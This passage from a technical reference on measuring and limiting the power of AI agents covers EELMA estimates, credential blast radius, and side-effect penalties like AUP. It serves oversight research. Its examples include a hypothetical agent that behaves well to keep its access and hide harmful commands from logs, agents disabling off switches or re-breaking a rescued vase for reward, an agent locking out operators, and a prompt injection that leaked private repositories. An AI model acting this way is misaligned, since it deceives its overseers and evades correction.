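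Two methods from October 2026 estimate potential empowerment, which is what this reference means by empowerment, rather than effective empowerment. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate it from logged transitions alone, whichever agent produced them. Like Gregor and colleagues, they measure how much information the choice among K policies, which they call skills, gives about the later state. For each skill, a network learns how likely the agent is to be in any given state later. It doesn't need to run the skill, because the probability of being in a state later can be computed from the probability at the next step, much as optimal values can. A second network adjusts the skills so that the states they lead to are easier to tell apart.

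Like the contrastive bound, this estimate has a cap that depends on K. With 16 skills and a discount rate of 0.9, it reaches its cap of 3.6 bits as soon as no two skills visit the same state after the start, even if their paths almost touch. Garg and colleagues therefore add noise to the actions, so that nearby paths overlap and only well-separated futures count as fully distinct. On simulated control tasks, the maps looked qualitatively right, and using the estimate as an extra training signal improved later exploration.

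Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, also learn skills, but by letting the agent act. A separate policy then moves towards states from which the skills work well. The information that skills transmit from a state is a lower bound on its empowerment, because better skills may exist. They applied this to a version of Crafter, a survival game in which each observation has 1,345 numbers and the agent has 17 actions. Early in training, their agents made tools, and built houses at night, when enemies appear. They counted only influence over the agent's inventory, to exclude trivial changes, and left out health because full control over it would include the ability to lose it. Their method suits a test copy of the server, where the agent can try things safely, but not an archive of logs.

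A log cannot show what an untried command does. If the maintenance agent has never issued the command that wipes the disk, a count gives 0 divided by 0, and a neural network gives a guess based on whichever commands it treats as similar. Garg and colleagues limit this problem by penalising skills that differ greatly from the actions in the data, which makes the estimate more reliable but restricts it to behaviour close to what the log already contains. An agent that behaves well in order to keep its access would leave a log without the harmful commands. The overseer then has to try the missing commands in a test copy or take their effects from the system's documentation, and add the results to the record before estimating anything.

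## Measuring the empowerment of language model agents

A language model agent reads text, such as a web page or the output of a command, writes an action and reads what comes back. The maintenance agent might read "disk 91% full" one day and "9% of disk space left" the next, and a program that counts states by their exact wording would treat these as two states. Song and colleagues built an estimator for such text, EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. EELMA estimates effective empowerment, so it covers only the control an agent exercises.

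### From recorded text to bits

EELMA applies the contrastive method to text in five steps.

1. Record many runs of the agent, saving the text it read and the action it took at every step.
2. Draw triples from the runs: an observation, the action that followed it and a later observation from the same run. The gap is random, with short gaps likelier than long ones, and a higher discount rate makes long gaps more common.
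3. Convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A pretrained network does this, giving texts of similar meaning similar lists.
4. Train a score for how much likelier the later observation is, given the earlier observation and the action, than it is in the data as a whole. Train another score that uses the earlier observation alone.
5. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average over all triples.

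Suppose the maintenance agent's log covers many servers, and one final configuration makes up 1 in 64 of all later observations. On the agent's current server, that configuration follows a quarter of the time overall, and every time the agent runs the command that sets it. The score is then log2 (1 ÷ 1/64) = 6 bits with the action and log2 (1/4 ÷ 1/64) = 4 bits without it. Knowing which server the agent is on accounts for 4 bits, and the command adds the other 2.

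Each score comes from a lower bound on mutual information, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound in either direction. Training also doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores. The network is trained to score the true later observation above the others in a batch of 256, and adding the same amount to all 256 scores doesn't change that comparison. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting errors may not cancel. Some of their estimates are negative, although the true quantity can't be.

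### Checking the estimates

Song and colleagues began with two games in which a program tracks the exact state. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved through a 5-by-5 grid with four boxes towards a randomly chosen square. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose four disks have 81 possible arrangements. The researchers computed effective empowerment by counting transitions between exact states and compared it with EELMA's estimates from the text. The rank correlation across states was between 0.80 and 0.94. In the grid, measured empowerment was very low when immovable boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when it had an open route, and highest when it could push the boxes.

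The counted values also come from recorded runs, so the check shows that EELMA can recover from text the values that counting gives from exact states. Both values depend on how the agent behaves. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, the measured empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the agent could still make the same moves.

They also had a small language model reword every observation. Counting then failed, with root-mean-square errors of 0.30 bits per state in the grid and 0.44 in the Hanoi puzzle. EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13, no worse than with fixed wording. But an appendix reports that EELMA's average estimate for Hanoi fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025 after rewording, against a counted value of 0.295. This is hard to reconcile with the error of 0.13, because an average that is 0.27 bits too low implies a root-mean-square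 error at least that large, unless the two calculations weight the states differently. Poor rewording may explain the drop, since one sample described disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

EELMA's estimates also depend on its text encoder and vary between trainings. On the reworded grid, changing the encoder reduced the typical error from 0.054 bits to 0.034, and leaving the encoder untrained raised it to 0.107. On web tasks, training EELMA three times on the same runs gave estimates of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.76 bits for GPT-4o on one site. An overseer should therefore keep the estimator's design fixed between measurements, train it several times and ignore changes smaller than the spread across trainings.

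### Websites and customer service

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a stand-in for general ability, so they compare it with success at tasks. They support the idea with a theorem adapted from Vivek Myers and colleagues, which assumes that goals are spread evenly over states, that every state is reachable, and that the agent tends to choose more rewarding actions. Under these assumptions, effective empowerment over a long horizon gives a lower bound on average reward. Goals in real tasks are spread less evenly, because most pages of a website are irrelevant to what any user wants to do.

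The main test used WebArena, a benchmark that hosts working copies of the code-hosting service GitLab, a Reddit-style forum, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. Agents had tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Each table cell gives the average empowerment reading in bits, followed by the average reward. Successes that took more steps received a smaller reward.

| Site | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3 |
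|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.51 / 0.063 | 0.42 / 0.032 | 0.38 / 0.035 |
| Reddit | 0.71 / 0.054 | 0.42 / 0.015 | 0.39 / 0.032 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.46 / 0.069 | 0.36 / 0.046 | 0.36 / 0.060 |
| Shopping | 0.69 / 0.066 | 0.50 / 0.070 | 0.55 / 0.059 |

Song and colleagues also ran the tests on a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B. They report rank correlations between empowerment and reward of 0.83 to 0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin. The averages in the table support this only loosely. GPT-4o has the highest empowerment and reward on all three sites, but on GitLab and Reddit GPT-4o-mini has higher empowerment than o3 and lower reward. With four models per site, the correlations may reflect little more than GPT-4o ranking first.

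Speed also affects the comparison. On Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%, but o3 earned less reward because its successful runs averaged 20 steps, compared with 14 for GPT-4o. EELMA also gives more weight to effects that come sooner, so a slow agent would tend to score lower than a fast one, even if it ends up controlling just as much.

Pooling all sixteen pairs of model and site lowers the correlation to 0.39. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would turn up by chance about one time in seven. Simpler statistics, such as the variety of pages visited or the length of a run, did worse, with correlations between −0.38 and 0.16. Part of the problem is that readings differ between sites. All three models in the table have higher readings on Shopping than on Shopping Admin, whatever their reward, so it makes little sense to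 compare readings from different environments.

On the Shopping site, reward didn't rise with empowerment. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already reach the pages they needed but failed at reasoning about prices, which more control over navigation doesn't help.

On the Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on the tasks but had an empowerment reading similar to those of GPT-4o-mini and o3, because it left the test site in 43 of its 106 runs (40.6%), more than twice the rate of any other model. Most of its outside visits went to the real Reddit, and many others to Reddit's help pages. These pages made its later observations more varied, which inflated the reading. The reading overstated the model's ability, but an overseer would want to know that an agent is leaving its assigned area. The reading alone can't distinguish such an agent from one that is good at its job. A list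 of the addresses the agent visited would show the difference.

Song and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on τ-bench, in which agents serve customers by calling software tools. On airline tasks, where the models succeeded 28% to 34% of the time, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 bits to 0.71 and 0.74. On retail tasks, where they succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, it fell with size. The smaller models made many different invalid tool calls and got a different error message for each, so their actions predicted the next observation very well.

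The small models did, in a narrow sense, control which error message appeared. The weakness is that the state description treated every error message as a separate outcome. Replacing them all with "call failed" before training would probably remove much of the effect. Across both task sets, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward, but this is based on only six data points, and the share of distinct states in a run had a correlation of 0.60 with reward.

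### The login study

*Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, an early summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gives concern about power-seeking as the reason for the project. The closest test of that concern used a version of the shop's administration site that no longer logged the agent in automatically. To do its tasks, the agent had to find a page listing usernames and passwords and use them to log in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without the memory it failed on all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182.

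Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits per run for valid usernames and passwords, and −0.094 for invalid ones. For passwords alone the averages were 0.154 and −0.112, a statistically significant gap. For usernames alone the gap was 0.204 bits but not significant. Song and colleagues point out that a correct username achieves nothing without the password. The small number of invalid usernames, 22 against 458 valid ones, could also explain the lack of significance. When averaged over single entries, valid usernames even had higher estimates than valid passwords, at 0.448 bits against 0.210, which is odd if the password is what grants access.

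This is good evidence that EELMA can detect a gain in access without being given a definition of a login. But the agent's instructions said where to find the credentials, and its tasks required them, so the study doesn't show an agent gaining access it shouldn't have. Song and colleagues also compare averages and don't report how often an ordinary click scores as high as a login.

A more serious limitation is that an action can score high only if the agent sometimes does something else in the same situation. The runs contained 244 correct passwords and 265 wrong ones. If these were the only possible actions, a correct password could score at most log2 (509/244) = 1.06 bits. If the agent got the password right 99% of the time, the limit would be 0.01 bits. An agent that logs in reliably would therefore get low scores for doing so, unless the overseer adds runs in which it fails or doesn't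 try.

### Asking a language model for the number

Song and colleagues tried a much simpler method, asking a language model how empowered the agent is. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition of empowerment and statistics on the recorded transitions, and its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. They conclude that a model can explain empowerment without being able to compute it.

The comparison was unfair to the model, though. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10 and gave 3.25 as an example of a good answer, while the counted averages were 0.134 bits in the grid and 0.295 in the Hanoi puzzle. The example is about 24 times the grid average and 11 times the Hanoi average. The test shows that such scores aren't in bits, but not whether the model could rank states correctly.

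### Which models have readings

The web and tool tests used only the models named above. In the text games, Song and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The newest model in any of the tests, o3, came out in April 2025, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published EELMA results for newer ones. *Epistemic Empowerment and Belief Curvature in LLM Agents* (MacDonald, 2026) uses a similar name for a different quantity, a measure of how models move between beliefs.

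The models' age matters because they succeeded on only 5% to 17% of the web tasks. Stronger agents would make fewer random errors, which should help with the τ-bench problem, but they would also succeed more consistently, which would make the login problem worse. The net effect is unknown.

### What a live deployment lacks

These tests had a bounded state, complete logs, repeated runs and effects that appeared before the recording stopped. A company that runs agents on live systems usually has none of these.

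WebArena is a handful of websites hosted on the researchers' own machines, but live agents increasingly use tools that aren't confined to a small, fixed environment. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 publicly available tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main standard for this purpose. Between November 2024 and February 2026, general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, grew from 41% of downloads to 50%. An agent with a browser can act on much of the web, and its log will show almost none of the actions it could have taken there.

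Logs are also incomplete, even for the model's developer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses almost a million tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic can't reliably link those calls into sessions, so it can't pair an action with a later observation from the same run, as EELMA requires. It also can't tell whether a financial trade an agent orders takes place. It can link requests in Claude Code, its own coding agent, which suggests that an agent's operator is better placed to measure it than the model's developer.

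Getting enough repeated runs is harder still. The web tests used 105 to 187 scored runs per model on each site, plus extra runs on goals that a language model wrote, and the games used 800 to 1,600. The estimates stabilized with about half the data, but that is still many runs in the same environment. A live server doesn't reset between runs, and users, software updates and other agents keep changing it.

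Successful web runs took between 14 and 22 steps on average, so the recordings captured their effects. Suppose the maintenance agent creates a spare account in March and first uses it in June. If each recording covers one session, the March recording won't include that use, and EELMA's estimate of empowerment for the step that created the account would be close to zero.

A test copy of the server solves some of these problems, since the company can reset it and log everything. But a copy rarely includes the outside services, colleagues and customers through which a live agent has much of its influence.

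### Counting what permissions can reach

Security teams have a similar problem when someone steals a password. They need to know quickly what the thief could do, which they call the blast radius, and knowing his intentions helps little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before somebody has to authorise a further step. For an agent, that depends on its credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, delegated tokens and any services that will act for it. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) tests AI tools on cloud security questions, including "Which identities give the widest reach if compromised?"

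In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) counted what leaked credentials would let someone do. They searched about ten million web pages for credentials that site owners had exposed by accident and found 119 working tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting service. (A token is a string of characters that works like a password.) Together the tokens gave permission to change 9,720 repositories, or code projects, 4,270 of them private. A single token opened between 0 and 3,496 repositories. Nine tokens could delete repositories, and 13 could administer whole organisations. One developer told them that the token they had found could only read public projects, then checked and found that it had full access.

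None of this required a record of behaviour or a model of the environment. A count like this rises as soon as the agent receives a credential, even if the agent has not used it, so it would catch the spare account that EELMA misses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a precise unit for agents, the pair of an operation and a resource, such as "write to repository A". An agent's effective authority is the set of pairs it can bring about, directly or through a credential or tool within reach. In the paper's example, a coding assistant receives a common type of GitHub token and can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository.

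Converting a count of permissions to bits requires knowing how the permissions combine. Suppose an agent has ten permissions and every choice leads to a distinct state. If it must use exactly one, it has ten possible outcomes, or about 3.3 bits. If it can use or leave each one independently, it has 1,024, or 10 bits. A count can also miss dangerous combinations. Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack in which text in a public repository instructed an agent to copy its user's private repositories and publish them. It worked because the agent could read untrusted text, read private data and write in public, permissions that are each common on their own.

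Weights can correct for the fact that some resources matter more than others. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) adds up the weights of all the services a credential can reach and multiplies the total by the probability that someone compromises the credential. An overseer who distrusts the agent itself should leave that probability out, because the agent already holds the credential. For the weights, *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes

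weight = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

with each factor between 0 and 1. Scope is the share of people and systems affected. A calendar entry scores 0.14 and a confidential team document 0.40, so access to three such documents counts for more than access to eight calendar entries. The weights bring back the judgement about what matters that empowerment avoids, much as POWER depends on the choice of goals.

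Counting only the permissions issued to an agent underestimates its power. When the maintenance agent's user account contains a command that opens the administrator account, the permission list has 5 entries, but the agent can reach 16 configurations. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security for language model agents, describes methods that represent permissions as a graph and count every resource a subject can reach in it. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) adds probabilities to estimate the share of a network that an attacker would compromise by moving from machine to machine. It averages this share over every possible starting machine, but an agent's starting point is known, so an overseer should calculate the share from there.

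Even a graph covers only the routes that somebody has recorded. Parkinson and colleagues list several that are missing from a record of issued permissions, such as credentials stored inside tools, tokens kept by a tool provider, and services that use their own authority on the agent's behalf. Counts also don't measure skill. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had the same route to the shop's passwords, but only GPT-4o used it successfully. The count works best as an inventory of authorised access that the overseer can update daily. Running EELMA or a similar estimator on a test copy can then check what the agent is able to do with that access.

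### How much access agents get

Available data suggest that agents often have more access than their tasks need. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Of these, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens, which usually work for anyone who obtains them. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. Long-lived keys are a problem when they leak, and Demir and colleagues found exposed credentials that had been public for 12 months on average.

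Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language model agents on 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. People don't restrict access much when asked, either. Parkinson and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people grant agents too much access to their data, though they become less willing to grant it after the agent makes mistakes.

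The tools available to agents have become more powerful. By Stein's count, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. Servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein's data count downloads rather than uses and leave out private tools, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the level of use.

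Anthropic's own figures are more reassuring. In its sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. The share of irreversible actions also measures only what agents did, and an agent with permission to delete everything could still act harmlessly. New Claude Code users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%.

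These sources describe tools, tokens and habits, but none counts what each deployed agent can reach. The organisations that run the agents would have to supply that count, since they hold the configuration files.

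## Penalising changes in attainable utility during training

Developers can also build a measure of power into an agent's training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If developers reduce the reward whenever an action changes what the agent could attain, the agent has a reason to do its task without gaining or losing much control.

The idea comes from research on side effects, meaning harm that an agent does because its reward function doesn't count it. An agent that earns points for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its path, and designers can't list in advance everything the agent might damage. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which preserves the agent's ability to pursue goals picked at random. Breaking an expensive machine makes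 it harder to achieve most goals in a factory, including the one the designers should have written down. If the agent avoids such actions, the designers can still correct the reward function later.

### The penalty, term by term

AUP replaces the task reward R with

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Scale(s) = sum over auxiliary goals i of Q_i(s, nothing)

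Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a now and then pursues that goal as well as possible. "Nothing" is an action that has no effect. The absolute value means that gains and losses both count. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty the same whether the goals' rewards are in ones or in thousands, and λ sets how much the penalty matters compared with the task.

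Suppose the maintenance agent is in the user account, and one of its commands opens the administrator account. There are three auxiliary goals, which give rewards only in final configurations:

- "patched" gives 1 per step in a configuration that both accounts can set;
- "fast" gives 1 in a configuration that only the administrator can set, and 0.8 in the user's best one;
- "operators locked out" gives 1 in an administrator configuration that deletes the operators' logins, and 0 elsewhere.

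At a discount rate of 0.9, staying forever in a configuration that gives 1 per step is worth 10. An agent that logs in as administrator can reach any such configuration in two steps, so each is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.10. An agent that does nothing for one step needs three steps to reach the administrator's configurations, so those are worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

| Auxiliary goal | After logging in | After doing nothing | Change |
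|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 8.10 | 8.10 | 0 |
| Fast | 8.10 | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| Operators locked out | 8.10 | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| Total | | 22.68 | 1.62 |

The scaled penalty is 1.62 / 22.68 = 0.071. With λ at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the agent loses 0.048 points for logging in. At the paper's default discount rate of 0.996, it would lose only 0.002.

The agent loses many more points by logging in if the chance to do so expires after this step. Doing nothing then leaves "fast" worth 6.48 and "operators locked out" worth 0, so the scaled penalty is 0.67 and logging in loses the agent 0.45 points. AUP therefore discourages an agent from taking an opportunity that is about to expire but, like POWER at a discount rate near 1, hardly registers the use of a password that was always available.

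### What to compare the agent with

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Earlier methods compared the current state with the starting state, or with the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built small grid environments to show how both baselines go wrong.

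In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it. This can't be undone, so an agent whose penalty uses the starting state as its baseline is penalised for the loss, even though it didn't cause it. Agents trained with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. A maintenance agent trained in the same way might block operators from deleting old backups.

In another, the belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every later step. Many of the agents with this baseline took the vase off, collected the points and put it back to break. Suppose a rescue earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.1 points for each later step with the vase intact. With 18 steps left, the agent loses 1.8 points if it leaves the vase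 in safety, more than the rescue earned, but only about 0.1 if it puts the vase back at once. A maintenance agent could similarly restart a failing service for the reward and then crash it again.

Comparing each action only with doing nothing on the current step removes this incentive, because the agent is then penalised only once for a rescue. But this comparison misses delayed effects. For example, if an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step. To catch such effects, Turner and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues both simulate several further steps of inaction, once after the action and once after doing nothing, and compare the results.

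The penalty still fails to prevent some delayed effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to leave a house to get to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalised when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing with inaction from the start would give it a reason to close the door.

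They therefore returned to the from-the-start baseline and used the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing its rescues. If the agent earns points for every step the vase is intact, it misses out on later points by putting the vase back. So the from-the-start baseline is reasonable when the task rewards lasting results. If the task rewards single acts, comparing step by step is safer.

The penalty requires doing nothing to be a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

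### Gains, losses and the size of the penalty

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals, as well as losses, to discourage it from preventing its own shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch raises its attainable utility compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this with the from-the-start baseline, where agents penalised only for losses disabled the off switch and agents penalised for any change did not. They add that penalising every change also makes it harder for the agent to bring about useful changes. Penalising only gains would limit power-seeking most directly, but the maintenance agent could then wipe the disk without penalty.

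In the environments of *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer attain anything for any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, and finishing the task earns 1 − λ. The agent never finishes if λ is above 1, but side effects return if λ is too small. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does useful work. This order is cautious, but if the agent is capable of serious harm, lowering λ even one step too far could cause it.

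The experiments used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but in one environment five were enough to keep the agent from wedging a box in a corner. That would be surprising if attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, because few random goals specifically reward keeping the box out of corners. The result suggests that many goals depend on the same options.

### Relative reachability and future tasks

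Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced before AUP, uses states instead of goals. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, and otherwise the discount rate raised to the number of steps needed to get there. The penalty is

average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still return to its starting state. That test gives the same result for one broken vase as for a hundred, so after the first irreversible act the agent has no reason to avoid others. For example, an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette would get no further penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

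Relative reachability penalises only losses of reachability. If the maintenance agent logs in as administrator and can log out again, every configuration is at least as close as before. Only the user account is further away, by one step, so its reachability falls from 1 to 0.9. Averaged over 18 states (two accounts and 16 configurations), the penalty is 0.006. Gaining direct access to 12 more configurations adds nothing to the penalty.

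AUP can reproduce relative reachability by using one auxiliary goal for each state and counting only losses. In practice, AUP learns values for a handful of goals, while exact relative reachability needs the distance between every pair of states, which is a trillion pairs for a million states.

Penalising a loss of empowerment would be simpler still, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would miss a loss of some states offset by a gain of others. If an agent puts a vase on the belt in place of the sushi, the vase breaks and the sushi survives, but the number of states the agent can reach may stay the same. Relative reachability counts the states lost with the vase, and the states gained with the sushi don't cancel them.

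The future-tasks method of 2020 uses a reward instead of a penalty. It assumes that the agent may get another task in the same environment after the current one, and the reward depends on how quickly the agent could complete a randomly chosen task. This reward alone leads the agent to take the sushi, because some future tasks involve the dish. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start, and count a task as complete only when both agents have reached its goal. Suppose the second agent is 5 steps from a goal and the discount rate is 0.9. The real agent gets 0.9⁵ = 0.59 if it is 5 steps away or closer, so it gains nothing by making the task easier than it would have been. If its own actions have left it 7 steps away, it gets 0.48. Relative reachability would penalise it by the difference, 0.11. In environments without randomness, the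 two methods give the same incentives.

The table gives the average number of harmful acts per episode. In the box puzzles, which are versions of Sokoban, an agent collecting coins can push boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
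| Future tasks, no second agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with second agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The neural network could run on it, but still left an average of one box stuck. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method gives no incentive to interfere, but only in environments where nothing happens by chance. Suppose a visitor breaks a vase one time in ten. The agent should leave the visitor alone in that case, and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other nine. Outside a simulation, it's unclear how the agent could know which case it is in.

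### The gridworld tests of AUP

*Conservative Agency* tested AUP in five grids. In each, the agent had up to 20 steps to earn 1 point, and a hidden score subtracted 2 points if it caused a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner;
- bumping into a person who paces back and forth;
- disabling an off switch;
- rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt;
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

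Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. "Yes" means that the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Starting state as baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Inaction from the start as baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
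| Losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No simulation of later steps | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

In these tests, relative reachability used inaction from the start as its baseline. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five if it used their baseline and absolute change, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for using random goals instead of reachability. Full AUP also had a perfect model of each grid for simulating later steps. Without one, it failed the off-switch test, which is the closest of the five to an overseer's concern.

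### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved from environments with dozens of states to ones with billions. They used SafeLife, a video game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns earn nothing, but the agent can destroy them by accident, and a small disturbance can spread. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

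The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, while a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, and the agent spent the next million steps learning to collect it. It spent the remaining 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
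|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent with a simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing patterns and when there were many green cells, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

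One randomly generated reward function was therefore enough to reduce side effects on all four tasks. Unlike the random gridworld goals, it used a compressed number that reflected the structure of the game. A cruder version, with random weights on a shrunken image, had little effect on the pattern-removal task but cut side effects by 48% when new cells appeared at random. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, the opposite of the gridworld result, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and the results depended on which levels those were. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, AUP kept 98% of the reward but left just over half of the side effects.

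### Work since 2020

These experiments used small agents that learned a game from scratch. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects in language model agents by testing finished models, for example by having another model imitate the tools so that risky actions do no damage. The paper itself focuses on training. On test tasks where a user's request could refer to more than one contact, none of its trained versions learned to ask which one the user meant.

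*POLAR* (2026) returns to the older idea of reversibility and scores each tool call by how well later calls could undo it. A call keeps its full score if another call can reverse it exactly, loses some of it if other calls can only compensate for it, and scores zero if it has an effect outside the system. The scores depend on the tools being labelled correctly.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty modelled on AUP when a language model agent is in use, not while it trains. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each is. Smaller models then score the actions, and the penalty adds up how far each score differs from the score of a cautious default action. λ changes after every step:

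new λ = λ + step size × (loss − target)

With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. λ therefore stays level when one step in ten is a violation.

The experiments used two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. With a 10% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game, where the agent kept 91% of its reward, and from 30.0% to 8.2% in the other, where it kept 76%. The test was easier than most real uses because the default action was the option with the fewest violations, as judged by the same kind of check that later measured the loss. A maintenance agent rarely has such a default.

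One test compared an adaptive version of AUP with the original, which uses a fixed λ, in a grid where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter, and the agent has to reach a goal without harming them. With λ fixed at 0.2, the original agent waited for up to 33 steps in a row in winter and visited 19 cells. The adaptive agent visited 36 cells but did more harm (55 against the original's 19). When their violation rates over the whole run were nearly equal, the adaptive agent earned 70 points and the original 62.

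Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after something has gone wrong. Its penalty also no longer measures power. The penalty reflects how differently other models rate an action, so it is only as informative about the agent's abilities as those models are.

### Helpers

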